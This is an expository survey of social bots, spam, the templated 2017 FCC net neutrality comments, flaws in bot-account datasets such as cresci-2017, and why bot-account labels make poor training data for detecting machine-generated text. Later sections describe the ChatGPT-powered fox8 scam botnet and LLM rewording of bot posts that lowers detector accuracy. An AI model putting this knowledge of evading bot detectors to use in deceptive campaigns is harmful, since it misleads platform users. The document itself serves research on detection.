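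*Introducing @Preacher_Bot* (2015) describes an experimental account that constructed its own sentences to explore religious language. The punctuation in Bible citations kept interfering, and its creator warned that the results might mean nothing. Any sentence it constructed that could pass as a preacher's would be deepfake text, but a Bible verse posted by the same account would not. The creator later explained on MediaCommons that the account's apparent admirers, some of whom asked it for prayers, were bots trying to draw attention to products.

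A program may have posted a "generated" tweet without composing its text. Almerekhi and Elsayed (2015), in *Detecting automatically-generated Arabic tweets*, produced the dataset whose bot tweets Harrag and colleagues later rejected. Their classifier sorted about 3,500 tweets into automated and manual with an accuracy of up to 92%. A tweet could count as automated even if a person wrote its words centuries ago, so this figure does not measure how well the classifier would recognise text that a program composed.

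### Advertisements, sexual content and malicious links

Researchers usually define spam by what the sender wants. *Spam Detection on Arabic Twitter*, by Mubarak, Abdelali and colleagues, treats it as unwanted advertising. *AraSpam*, another study of Arabic posts, sorts spam tweets by their purpose. It also labels tweets and accounts separately, because legitimate accounts occasionally post spam and vice versa.

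A typical job-offer spammer posts the same few lines many times, promising high pay for work at home and asking readers to send a private message. A spammer with a malicious link may need only "Is this you in the video?", since the harm comes from the page behind the link. In both cases, a person wrote the words once and they were then reused. If a program does the reposting, the account is a bot, but the message is still not deepfake text because a person wrote it.

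Accounts that post sexual content often work the same way, combining a photograph with a stock phrase and a link to a paid site or a scam. However, a sexual subject doesn't show whether a person or a machine wrote the post. In *The Anatomy of Online Deception*, Everett, Nurse and Erola (2016) trained models to write about several topics and asked judges whether a person had written the results. Text about adult topics deceived the judges most often, whatever their background. Across the experiment, typical internet users were twice as likely to be deceived as security researchers. A bot that generated its own sexual messages could therefore have been fairly convincing even with 2016 technology.

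Bots can also help spread spam without writing any of it. Albadi and colleagues cite an earlier study that classed about 74% of tweets in trending Saudi hashtags as spam and suggested that bots sometimes work together to extend its reach by liking and retweeting it.

### Accounts that supply little wording of their own

A fake follower account raises someone's follower count. It may never post, leaving a text detector nothing to examine. A retweet bot republishes other accounts' posts, sometimes every tweet under a chosen hashtag. If a language model wrote the original, the retweet repeats deepfake text that the bot's operator didn't generate.

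Weather feeds can publish new sentences. A program might take figures from a forecast and post "Leeds: 14°C, rain by evening, wind 20 km/h". That exact line may never have been posted before, but a person wrote the template and the program only inserted the data. Fagni and colleagues note that software for turning data into text still relied mainly on such templates in 2020.

News feeds usually copy a headline and add a link. They can be useful, but automated feeds can also have a political purpose. Albadi and colleagues mention a network of 130 bots that was active for 35 weeks during the Syrian civil war and mainly relayed reports from a single, highly biased news source. The operators were trying to influence people, but the text came from the news source.

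A sockpuppet is a false identity used by a real person, such as a restaurant owner who poses as a customer to praise the food. The owner may have written and posted every word, so neither a bot detector nor a machine-text detector is designed to catch the false identity.

### The net neutrality comments

Templates are harder to classify when they have many blanks and imitate independent opinions. A well-known example comes from a government consultation, although the same method would work for posts. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments as it prepared to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from charging more for some kinds of data than for others.

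#### How the template worked

Some of the comments came from templates that offered several phrases for each blank. Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2017) breaks down one sentence that supported repeal and mentioned Tom Wheeler, the FCC chairman under President Obama.

| Part of the sentence | Available wording | Options |
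|---|---|---|
| Request | urge, advocate, encourage | 3 |
| Action | overturn, rescind | 2 |
| Person blamed | the previous administration, Obama, Wheeler, or both men | 4 |
| Thing to repeal | order, plan, decision, policy, scheme | 5 |
| Alleged aim | take over, control, regulate | 3 |
| Target | broadband, the web, the internet, internet access | 4 |

Any option can go with any other, so there are 3 × 2 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 4, or 1,440, possible sentences. Adding a second sentence with as many options would give 1,440 × 1,440, or more than two million, different comments that all make the same request.

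#### How analysts found the comments

A search for identical text misses most comments of this kind. Data scientist Jeff Kao described another method in HackerNoon's *More than a Million Pro-Repeal Net Neutrality Comments were Likely Faked* (2017). He first counted exact duplicates, which reduced the 22 million comments to 2,955,182 different texts. He then represented the meaning of each text as a vector (a list of numbers) by averaging the vectors of its words. Words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors, so replacing "overturn" with "rescind" changes the average very little.

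Next, a clustering program grouped texts with similar vectors into nearly 150 clusters. The largest cluster in favour of repeal was odd because its comments had much the same tone and meaning but different wording. Kao used search patterns to line up the matching phrases, which revealed the sets of synonyms. He counted 1.3 million comments built from them, hardly any of which were exact copies.

Careless submission also left traces in the public comments to the FCC on net neutrality. Some comments gave the sender's state as "{STATE}", a placeholder the program had failed to fill, according to Benton Institute's *Millions of comments sent to FCC through bulk system*. On at least five occasions, more than 24,000 identical comments arrived in a single second, according to Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality*. The Technology Policy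 Institute found about 9 million comments from email domains associated with a fake-address generator, and more than 95% of those opposed repealing the net neutrality rules. These traces are good evidence of bulk submission or false identities, but weak evidence of who wrote the comments.

#### What was fake about them

Repeated wording did not make a comment fraudulent. Many of the duplicates and near duplicates came from ordinary campaigns that gave supporters a letter to send, as Fortune (2017) points out in its account of Kao's work. In the Technology Policy Institute's view, even a comment with interchangeable phrases could be legitimate if a real person picked the options and signed it.

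The New York attorney general found that Broadband for America, an industry group, had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). The firms hired to recruit supporters had used real people's names without permission, which would have been just as fraudulent if a person had written each comment by hand. One firm took the names and contact details of about 1.4 million people from records that hackers had stolen, as BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reports.

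The word "bots" blurred this distinction. Stanford CIS's *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) analysed the roughly 800,000 comments that remained after Kao set aside duplicates and clusters. His method filtered out repeated language, so it also excluded form letters that real people deliberately sent. The remaining comments may be a good guide to what people wrote in their own words, but counting them is a poor way to measure how many people took part.

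#### Are they deepfake text?

The 1.3 million comments could reasonably be called deepfake text. They looked enough like individual opinions to be hard to spot among millions of others, and a program produced wording that probably no person had written in full. The small Markov chain that produced "my train is asleep again" counted as composing for a similar reason.

The template's author designed each sentence and approved every option for every blank, so that person could know in advance that any combination would be grammatical and would support repeal. Nobody approved the word combinations available to the Markov chain, so it could produce text about a sleeping train.

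The comments are therefore better classed as scripted posts. Fagni and colleagues similarly list gap-filling and search-and-replace separately from deepfakes, although they also call search-and-replace a text generation technique and note that it can deceive people. The boundary is still a matter of degree. A program that replaced most of the words in a comment with thesaurus synonyms nobody had checked would be doing much more of the composing. A dataset with such texts should mark them as templates so that its users can decide whether to count them.

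### When a spammer or bot operator uses a language model

Campaigns were already moving towards more varied wording before language models became common. In the FCC's 2014 consultation on net neutrality, 76% of the comments were easily recognisable form letters, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Critiques of 2017 FCC Comment Process Also Apply to 2014*. The form letters of 2017 rotated their phrases and were harder to identify. A language model can also change the argument, the order and the supposed author's personality, so an analyst may have no template to reconstruct.

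Suppose the job-offer spammer asks a model for 500 versions of the advertisement, some for students and some for nurses, and uses software to post them. Each message is spam because of its purpose, and it is also deepfake text if it reads as though a person wrote it. The account is an AI-powered bot account. If the spammer pastes in the messages by hand instead, their classification stays the same, but the account is no longer automated. The fox8 scam network combined spam, deepfake text and AI-powered bot accounts.

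The same change could happen to harmless accounts. A prayer service could use a model to write a new prayer every morning instead of choosing an existing one. The subscriber, the schedule and the religious purpose would stay the same, but the posts would become generated text. One account could also publish a copied verse, a generated prayer and a typed message on the same day, so each post would need its own label to record the difference.

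A sceptic could object that these distinctions date from a time when most bots could only copy. Models are now cheap and write well, so any operator can use one to generate posts. On this view, "bot post" and "machine-generated post" will soon mean much the same thing, and moderators should concentrate on removing harmful automation, whatever its method.

Detecting machine-generated text matters less for scams, because a moderator who finds a thousand accounts promoting a fraudulent investment can remove them without settling who wrote the posts. But not every operator of fake or automated accounts has a reason to use generated text, even if it is cheap. Fake followers don't need to post anything, retweet bots repeat other people's posts, and a prayer app's subscribers may want scripture precisely because no machine wrote it. Meanwhile, people who run their own accounts can post text from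 a chatbot.

Detecting automated posting also takes different evidence from detecting generated text. A shared web address or 24,000 submissions in one second can show that software published the posts, but not whether their text was copied, templated or generated. Wording might reveal that a language model wrote a post without indicating whether a person or a program published it. Confusing automated posting with generated text can harm innocent users. Albadi and colleagues found 18 Islamic posting apps among the accounts they studied and suspected that these apps had led Botometer to give some human users high bot scores, though they did not test this explanation. If researchers then labelled those users' posts "bot" and trained a text detector on them, it would learn to treat scripture as machine writing.

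The remedies also differ. A platform can limit how often an app posts or withdraw its access, which would reduce automated prayers but wouldn't stop a person from pasting in generated reviews. A rule requiring writers to disclose AI text would cover those reviews but not the copied prayers. Abokhodair and colleagues warn that suspending every automated account would also remove memorials to the dead. In the net neutrality case, BuzzFeed News reports that three companies agreed to pay more than $4.4 million and reform their future campaigns. That remedy addressed comments submitted in people's names without their consent, and it would have been equally appropriate if a language model had written all of them.

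## What the labels in bot-account datasets record

To train or test a bot detector, researchers need accounts that they already know to be bots or humans. Platforms keep their methods of finding bots secret, and few bot operators identify themselves, so researchers have to find and label accounts themselves. An account's label may be based on a purchase, a shared link or a burst of simultaneous retweets, none of which shows whether a program wrote the account's posts.

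### How researchers label accounts

*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) reviews the Twitter datasets that bot researchers commonly share. People assigned most of the labels after looking at the accounts, but the labels in some datasets were based on other evidence.

| Method | Example | Evidence for the label "bot" |
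|---|---|---|
| Hand labelling by researchers | rtbust-2019 | Researchers judged the account to be automated |
| Hand labelling by crowdworkers | twibot-2020 | People hired online judged it to be automated |
| Honeypots | caverlee-2011 | Decoy accounts attracted it, and a partly automated check followed |
| Purchase | vendor-purchased-2019 | A seller of followers supplied it |
| Known links | yang-2013 | It posted links from public blacklists |
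| Self-declaration | botwiki-2019 | It identified itself as a bot |

These kinds of evidence support different conclusions. A purchased follower is certainly fake, but an account that posts malicious links may be run by a person. The self-declared bots are harmless accounts that, for example, post computer-generated art or announce world holidays. When a detector is trained on a mixture of these datasets, all of these accounts have the same label.

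The meaning of the label "human" also varies. In yang-2013, it means that an account appeared in the same search as the spammers but had not posted a malicious link. Another dataset consists of verified celebrities, and another consists of accounts whose owners passed a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop programs. Passing it shows that a person was present once, but software could still do most of the posting.

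Hand labelling depends on people being able to tell bots from humans. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more inclined to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* reports that researchers regard crowdsourcing as slow and error-prone, though still useful for building datasets. Some accounts, such as cyborg accounts and those that speak for a university, fit neither the bot label nor the human one. Researchers sometimes drop accounts on which annotators disagree, which makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes hard cases that a detector would meet in use.

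### The accounts in cresci-2017

The cresci-2017 dataset is one of the most widely used. Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) published it in *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots* as evidence that a new generation of spambots could pass for ordinary users. They called these social spambots and the older, cruder ones traditional spambots.

| Group | Accounts | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 3,474 | Answered a question from the researchers |
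| Social spambots 1 | 991 | Retweeted a candidate for mayor of Rome |
| Social spambots 2 | 3,457 | Promoted Talnts, an app for hiring artists |
| Social spambots 3 | 464 | Advertised products on Amazon |
| Traditional spambots, four groups | 2,661 | Posted malicious links, scams or job offers |
| Fake followers | 3,351 | Inflated other accounts' follower counts |

The Rome accounts belonged to a marketing firm that worked for one of the losing candidates in 2014. Their profiles used stolen photographs and invented biographies, and they had thousands of followers. Each account posted a few tweets a day, mainly quotations from famous people, songs and YouTube videos. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted him within minutes. Dozens of people replied to the quotations, but none received an answer.

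The Talnts accounts mostly posted harmless messages and occasionally urged a particular user to buy the app's premium version. The Amazon accounts also mixed product links with harmless tweets. The traditional spambots were more repetitive. Some told users to claim a cash prize, and others kept posting job offers. The researchers bought the fake followers from three online sellers in April 2013. These accounts averaged about 58 tweets each, compared with about 2,400 for the genuine accounts.

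Much of this text is copied or scripted. The quotations came from famous people, the retweets from the candidate, and the job offers from the advertisement's writer. The descriptions of the groups don't indicate that a program composed new sentences for any of them.

To label the social spambots, the researchers first collected every account that had behaved suspiciously, such as all those that had retweeted the candidate. They then looked for shared behaviour across the accounts' timelines. They classified about half of the candidate's retweeters as bots, along with 94.5% of the accounts that had used the Talnts hashtag and 89% of those that had posted suspicious Amazon links.

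Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) report in *Social Fingerprinting* that two postgraduate students labelled the Rome and Amazon accounts and that a doctoral student settled their disagreements. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Kappa was 0.824 for the Rome accounts but only 0.351 for the Amazon accounts, so the "bot" labels in the Amazon group are less certain.

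To collect genuine accounts, the researchers sent Twitter users a simple question, checked the replies by hand, and kept only the accounts that answered. A reply is good evidence that a person was using the account, but not that the person wrote all its posts. For example, someone who had a prayer app posting to their account automatically could have answered the question, and the account would then count as human even though some of its posts were automated.

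### How well people recognised the bots

Cresci and colleagues also tested whether ordinary users could tell these accounts apart. This experiment produced the earlier figures of 91% for older bots and 24% for newer ones.

The researchers recruited workers through CrowdFlower, a website that paid people for small online tasks, and accepted only experienced Twitter users. The workers labelled 4,428 accounts as spambots, genuine or impossible to classify, and earned 10 US cents for every five accounts. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority decided its label. The researchers mixed in test questions with known answers and kept only the workers who got more than 70% right, which left 247 workers from 42 countries. During the experiment, 142 accounts became unavailable, leaving 4,286.

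| Type of account | Judged | Correctly classified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 1,516 | 1,385 | 91% |
| Social spambots | 1,393 | 328 | 24% |
| Genuine accounts | 1,377 | 1,267 | 92% |

The test questions used traditional spambots, genuine accounts and accounts that were no longer available. The researchers had therefore selected workers who were good at recognising the first two types, and the high scores for those types partly reflect this selection. The low score for social spambots is more informative. Among them, workers recognised 51% of the Amazon accounts but only 8% of the Rome accounts.

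The workers' errors are more likely to have come from looking at accounts one at a time than from wrong labels in the dataset. A profile full of quotations looks normal until someone notices that hundreds of other accounts retweeted the same politician within the same few minutes. Wrong labels could explain some of the errors on the Amazon accounts, about which the two students often disagreed, but the workers did far worse on the Rome accounts, where the students' agreement was excellent.

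Cresci and colleagues concluded that annotators should compare accounts in groups. If a dataset's annotators judged accounts individually, they may have labeled sophisticated bots "human". Workers in their study also made the opposite error, classifying 110 real people as spambots.

### The earthquake question

Even with accurate labels, a detector can learn to recognize how the accounts were collected rather than which ones are bots, if researchers collected the bots and the humans in different ways. Hays and colleagues looked for such differences in ten datasets and a larger collection called pan-2019, which combines several others. On each, they trained simple decision trees that classified an account using at most four yes-or-no questions. If a tree performed almost as well as a complex model, its questions showed what the complex model might be relying on.

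On cresci-2017, a decision tree classified 98% of accounts correctly using only whether the account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake". It labeled accounts that had as human and the rest as bots. Its accuracy was within two percentage points of that of the best published model, a neural network. Labeling every account a bot would have been correct for about 76%.

The human accounts mentioned earthquakes more often than people usually do. Hays and colleagues looked up several of them and found that after each had tweeted the word "earthquake", an automated account had replied to ask about the person's situation. The dataset's creators later confirmed in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025) that they had taken the human accounts from an earlier project that used Twitter to gather information about natural disasters. The "simple question" used to certify the accounts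 as human was part of that project.

The label "human" in cresci-2017 marks people who had tweeted about an earthquake and then answered a question about it. This rule accurately describes how researchers found those people, but using it to detect bots across Twitter would misclassify people who live where earthquakes are rare and had none to tweet about.

A second question worked about as well. According to Fast Company Middle East, the question was whether the account had liked more than 16 tweets in its lifetime. It would fail on any bot programmed to like tweets, although it sounds more like a real difference between people and bots than the first question does.

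Other datasets had similar shortcuts. In twibot-2020, classifying accounts only by whether they were verified gave an accuracy of 82%, within five percentage points of the best model. The dataset's creators started from well-known users and followed their connections, which probably brought in many verified people, and they automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In caverlee-2011, an account's creation date was an important clue. That dataset's creators spent about eight months catching active spammers, whose accounts tend to be new because Twitter keeps suspending the old ones.

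Simple rules worked less well on rtbust-2019, where the tree reached only 71%, 22 points below the best model. That dataset's creators had identified bots by the suspicious timing of their retweets, and Hays and colleagues did not have the timing data. The exception fits their explanation because the best clue was again the one the labellers had used.

### Moving a detector to another dataset

When Hays and colleagues trained a random forest on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually did no better than guessing. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees and can learn more complicated patterns than one small tree. If simple rules worked because bots really are simple, a classifier trained on one dataset should also have worked on others.

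They then trained on all but one of the datasets and tested on the one left out. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset left out | On the datasets used for training | On the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| twibot-2020 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
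| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The first three results held up. Hays and colleagues attribute such cases to datasets that share accounts or that researchers collected and labelled in similar ways. The 3,351 fake followers in cresci-2017 are also the only bots in cresci-2015, so leaving out one dataset still leaves the same accounts in the other. A good score on cresci-2015 is therefore weak evidence that a classifier can recognise unfamiliar bots.

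The forest did worse on yang-2013 than its score of 0.62 suggests. The published figures imply that it recognised nearly all of the 1,000 bots, which are also in cresci-2017, but flagged about three quarters of the 10,000 human accounts as bots. Those errors lowered its plain accuracy to 0.32.

Even within one type of bot, each dataset covers a narrow and recognisable set of accounts, so a detector with a specialised classifier for each type may still fail on accounts from other datasets. Hays and colleagues took only the spambots and trained a small decision tree to predict which of seven datasets each came from. It achieved a balanced accuracy of 0.75, when random guessing would have scored less than 0.15. One group had tweeted heavily in Italian, for instance, and another had liked several tweets, while most spammers had liked none.

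The poor results in these transfer tests don't establish how a text classifier would transfer, because neither the pairwise nor the leave-one-out tests used the wording of posts. To compare datasets fairly, the researchers restricted the pairwise tests to four counts that almost all the datasets included: an account's followers, the accounts it followed, its tweets and the Twitter lists that included it. The leave-one-out tests seem to have used the same counts. The earthquake rule did use text, but Hays and colleagues tested it only within cresci-2017.

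In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci and his co-authors dispute the analysis's methods and conclusions. One of their objections is information leakage, in which details of the test data influence a classifier's design and inflate its score. If that happened here, the earthquake rule's 98% score may be too high. Leakage would not change where the human accounts came from, which the dataset's creators confirmed.

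### From labelled accounts to labelled tweets

Account-level labels have been applied to individual posts partly because neural networks need a lot of training data. *Deep Neural Networks for Bot Detection* (Kudugunta and Ferrara, 2018) used the genuine accounts and the three groups of social spambots from cresci-2017, about 8,400 labelled accounts that had posted nearly 12 million tweets. Giving each tweet its account's label produced over a thousand times as many training examples without further annotation.

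An LSTM trained on the text of single tweets was right 95.5% of the time. Adding details such as the number of retweets and hashtags raised this to 96.3%. About 71% of the tweets came from genuine accounts, so a classifier that labelled every tweet "human" would have been right about 71% of the time.

Their main question was whether a bot or a human account had posted a given tweet. For that purpose, the label copied from the account to the tweet is correct as long as the account's label is. When a Rome bot posted a line from a famous author, the tweet was correctly labelled as posted by a bot, but the label would be wrong as a statement about authorship because a person wrote the line. Likewise, the candidate's own tweets would count as bot tweets whenever one of his bots retweeted them.

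Kudugunta and Ferrara moved towards this second reading when they hoped that tweet-level detection would find accounts that mixed bot-generated and human-generated tweets. But a classifier could not learn to tell these tweets apart directly from the labels, because every tweet from an account had the same label.

Garcia-Silva, Berrio and Gomez-Perez (2019), in *An Empirical study on Pre-trained Embeddings and Language Models for Bot Detection*, used bot detection to test whether language models trained on books and encyclopedias could handle the informal language of Twitter. They applied the same procedure to another dataset, taking 500,000 tweets from 1,208 human accounts and 722 bot accounts and labelling each tweet "according to the account label". The bots used more hashtags, about 0.47 per tweet against 0.29 for the humans. A classifier could use that difference to recognise promotional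 accounts without learning anything about how a program composes sentences.

In *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets*, Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic (2018) labelled tweets individually, although their paper is sometimes grouped with this work. They were helping linguists collect tweets that people in the Nordic countries had written themselves. In a random sample of 10,000 tweets from January 2017, they classed 2,251 as autogenerated, meaning that a program had supplied at least part of the natural language.

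This definition classifies a tweet by how its wording was produced, regardless of who runs the account. If a fitness app posts "I was out walking 8.02 km" for a user, the tweet is autogenerated even though the account belongs to a person. If an app passes on a caption that the user typed, the tweet is human. A bot that retweets a person's words doesn't produce an autogenerated tweet either, because it adds no language. The account-level method could mislabel the tweet in all three cases.

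The autogenerated tweets were still very different from deepfake text. Many were scripted posts from weather bots and apps that filled in templates. A classifier that used only the text found 1,089 of 1,131 autogenerated tweets in one half of the data and wrongly flagged nine human ones. Lundberg and colleagues explain that weather bots tend to repeat the same vocabulary. Most of the tweets the classifier missed came from people using apps, such as one that announced the user's location.

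When Fagni and colleagues introduced TweepFake, they objected that the tweets in both studies came from many kinds of bot, including spambots and cyborgs, so the task was not specifically to detect deepfake text. That is a fair description of both datasets. They also objected that people had labelled the tweets account by account, and cited the CrowdFlower experiment to show that people are unreliable at this. This objection applies to Garcia-Silva and colleagues, but Lundberg and colleagues judged individual tweets, although they also consulted each user's earlier tweets. The CrowdFlower workers did well on the more repetitive bots, so the experiment does not show that people would struggle to recognise a weather report from a template.

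TweepFake also takes its labels from accounts, but the makers of these accounts had said that they used a text generator. Mahdipour Saravani and colleagues chose TweepFake over cresci-2017 for its text rather than its labels. They wanted text from recent language models and found that the bot tweets in cresci-2017 followed specific patterns that made them too easy to detect.

### Old labels in 2025 and 2026

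Researchers have kept using these datasets, although most describe Twitter as it used to be. In late 2024 Lopez-Joya and colleagues tested their detector on cresci-2015, cresci-2017 and twibot-2020, which they described as among the most widespread datasets in the field. Their initial account features included the number of tweets an account had liked and whether it was verified. Hays and colleagues had already shown that the number of likes nearly separates bots from humans in cresci-2017, and that verification accounts for much of the separation in twibot-2020. A high score on these datasets may therefore still reflect how their creators collected the accounts.

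Replacing bot-account datasets is expensive because X now charges for most access to its data. Old datasets can also be hard to recover because some researchers publish only account IDs, leaving others to download the profiles and tweets. Hays and colleagues left out two datasets of this kind because too much time had passed.

Downloading the accounts again would also change the mix of account types. When Cresci and colleagues checked their accounts some years after collecting them, 96.5% of the genuine accounts were still available, but only 25% of the fake followers and one of the 100 bots that spread scam links were. Rebuilding the dataset from a list of accounts at that point would have lost most of the crudest bots and kept nearly all the social spambots.

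Some researchers have recently avoided the problem by generating the text themselves. Trokhymovych and colleagues, for example, knew which Reddit and Telegram messages were their own models' imitations, so they did not have to judge any accounts. The labels for generated messages in such a dataset are reliable, but the messages were made for an experiment and are not posts that operators chose to publish.

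## Why a detector trained on bot-account labels may miss generated text

A developer could train a text classifier on tweets from accounts labelled "bot" and "human", find that it works well on other tweets from the same dataset, and offer it as a detector of machine-generated text. There are reasons to expect it to fail in that role:

1. The label records who or what runs an account, which leaves open where the words of each post came from.
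2. The bots in the training data mostly copied or repeated text.
3. A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data.
4. Generated text lacks the signs that separated those bots from people.
5. Success at recognising the bots' posts therefore does not carry over to generated posts.

The conclusion is a prediction that the detector will transfer poorly, meaning that it will perform badly on a kind of data its training did not include. Some of the four premises behind this prediction are better supported than others.

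### Two questions about the same words

A program that sees only the text of a post can estimate either of two probabilities:

P(account automated | text)

P(text generated | text)

Training on account-level labels teaches a classifier to estimate P(account automated | text), the probability that software runs the account given the wording of the post. A detector of generated text must instead estimate P(text generated | text), the probability that a program composed the post given its wording.

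Leaving cyborg accounts aside, every post belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether software runs the account and whether a program composed the text. Posts by AI-powered bots count towards both probabilities, and posts that people write themselves count towards neither. Subtracting one probability from the other removes both groups and leaves

P(account automated | text) − P(text generated | text) = P(automated account, text not generated | text) − P(person's account, text generated | text).

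Suppose apps publish 60% of the tweets that contain a certain verse of the Quran, and people type the rest. A tweet with that verse then has a 0.6 probability of coming from an automated account and a 0 probability of containing generated text. Now suppose people paste a passage written by a chatbot into 90% of the posts that contain it, and bots publish the other 10%. A post with that passage has only a 0.1 probability of coming from an automated account, but a probability of 1 of containing generated text.

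The two probabilities are equal when the two terms on the right of the equation are equal. The simplest case is a platform where automated accounts publish only generated text and nobody else publishes any, so both terms are zero. The terms can also be equal by chance, if bots that copy a given text are as common as people who paste it in from a model.

Bot posts and generated posts don't have to match exactly for a detector trained on account labels to be useful. If the posts that probably came from bots were also those a program had probably composed, the detector could still rank posts usefully. Whether they are depends on what bots and people are posting at the time.

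### An invented example with links

Suppose a classifier learns one rule, "a link means a bot", from a dataset in which 95% of bot posts and 20% of human posts contain a link. If someone then uses it to look for generated posts, only 2% of which contain a link, it will miss the other 98%.

| Posts | Share with a link | Share the rule gets right |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled bot posts | 95% | 95% |
| Human posts | 20% | 80% |
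| Generated posts | 2% | 2% |

On the original task, balanced accuracy is the average of 95% and 80%, or 0.875. On the new task, it is the average of 2% and 80%, or 0.41, which is worse than random guessing. Reversing the rule would raise it to 0.59, but the developer would have no reason to do so without labelled generated posts to test it on.

The rule still detects the old bots' posts as well as before, and it classifies human posts exactly as before. Accuracy falls only because the generated posts it now has to catch differ from the old bots' posts. If half of the generated posts contained a link, balanced accuracy would be 0.65, and if 95% did, it would not fall at all. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much generated posts resemble the old bots' posts.

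Real differences between bots and humans are smaller than the one in the invented example. In *Understanding Transformers for Bot Detection in Twitter*, Garcia-Silva, Berrio and Gomez-Perez (2021) counted 0.83 links per tweet for bots and 0.58 for humans in the account-labelled tweets from their 2019 study. A real classifier also combines many clues, some of which might still help when the task is to detect generated text.

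### How well the premises hold

#### Labels and who runs the account

Most bot-account datasets label the account, but some of these labels depend partly on wording. The annotators of Garcia-Silva and colleagues' data cited the style and patterns of the tweets as strong signs of automation. Their labels therefore partly reflect the text, but only whether it looked automatic to annotators in 2017 or earlier. They could have labelled a fluent bot as human, and a classifier trained on its posts would then have learned to classify fluent generated text as human.

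#### Copied and repeated text

Mahdipour Saravani and colleagues complain that the bot tweets in cresci-2017 follow easily spotted patterns, which fits what is known of the accounts. Their complaint is an informed judgement rather than a measurement, because they do not name the patterns or count the tweets that show them.

The premise is less secure for newer datasets. TwiBot-22 is a large collection of Twitter accounts from 2022 and earlier. By 2022, anyone with some technical skill could run GPT-2, and an unknown share of the bots in the dataset may have posted text generated with it.

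#### Learning whatever separates the classes

This premise has the best support, since Hays and colleagues could separate most of the bots from the humans in cresci-2017 with one question about earthquakes. Garcia-Silva and colleagues' results also fit it. Of the language models they trained to classify single tweets by text alone, the best, a version of GPT-2, reached an F-score of 0.86. A much simpler linear classifier reached 0.80, so most of the separation did not require sophisticated analysis of the text.

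Garcia-Silva and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and BERT, a language model built for analysing text, to locate the links, hashtags and mentions in a tweet. GPT-2 did better, with an F-score of 0.81 for picking out whole links against BERT's 0.50. It was also slightly better at recognising bots. GPT-2 may have used the links to recognise them, but a comparison of two models cannot establish that, and they did not draw that conclusion.

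#### Generated text without the old signs

The argument is weakest when the operator's purpose requires particular content. A language model removes the need to repeat a message word for word, but a scammer who wants people to visit a website still has to include the link somewhere. Hashtags, slogans and a narrow range of subjects can remain in generated posts for the same reason. Whether these signs of bot activity appear therefore depends on the operator's purpose as well as the generator.

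Generated text can also have signs of its own. *TeleTwin* used a language model to write the messages of simulated Telegram channels, and these messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than those of the real channels. A classifier trained on older bots would have had no examples of this sign to learn from, and the sign cannot be detected in a single post anyway.

In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) had language models reword the posts of known bots but left the accounts otherwise unchanged. Existing detectors became less accurate, while detectors built on language models were affected much less. Rewording removed some, but not all, of the signs the older detectors relied on. It is therefore safer to say only that generated text may lack these signs, and that a detector trained on bot-account labels may miss it.

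### The fox8 botnet

The fox8 network is an example of AI-powered bot accounts outside the laboratory. Yang and Menczer (2023) looked for such accounts in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* by searching Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023. ChatGPT often used this phrase when it refused a request, and some bots posted these refusals by accident. The search returned 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

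Yang and Menczer checked 100 of the accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were posting or retweeting ChatGPT's output. So when a post contained the phrase, a language model had very likely composed the text, but the chance that software ran the account was only about one in four.

Some of the bot-like accounts repeatedly linked to the same three websites. The sites posed as news outlets, took their articles from established publishers and prompted visitors to install suspicious software. Yang and Menczer selected the 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the network after one of the sites.

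#### How the accounts behaved

Individually, the accounts were unremarkable. They averaged 74 followers and 150 tweets, and most were more than seven years old. Many occasionally posted selfies that the operator had copied from Instagram and other websites. About 26% of their tweets were original, 36% were replies and 38% were retweets or quotes.

Yang and Menczer found the signs of automation by comparing the accounts with one another. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with much less variation than is usual among people. Two fox8 accounts were about 12 times as likely to be linked by a reply as two of the other accounts that had used the tell-tale phrase, although such replies were rare in both groups. The bots also had similar mixes of original posts, replies and retweets, while people's mixes varied widely.

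The bots' recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed ChatGPT had written them. In 81% of these, ChatGPT refused to write something harmful, and in 12% it said it could not do what the operator had asked, such as browse Twitter. These proportions are a poor guide to the rest of the network's output, because harmful requests are the most likely to produce a refusal.

#### Botometer's scores

Yang and Menczer ran all the accounts through Botometer, which uses features of an account's profile, its connections and the content of its posts. Botometer gives each account an overall score from 0 to 5 and separate scores for particular classes of bot.

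Botometer rated nearly all of the bots as more like people than like bots. With a cut-off of 2.5, its recall was close to zero on the overall score and on every other score. This did not surprise Yang and Menczer, because the developers had trained that version of Botometer before ChatGPT was released.

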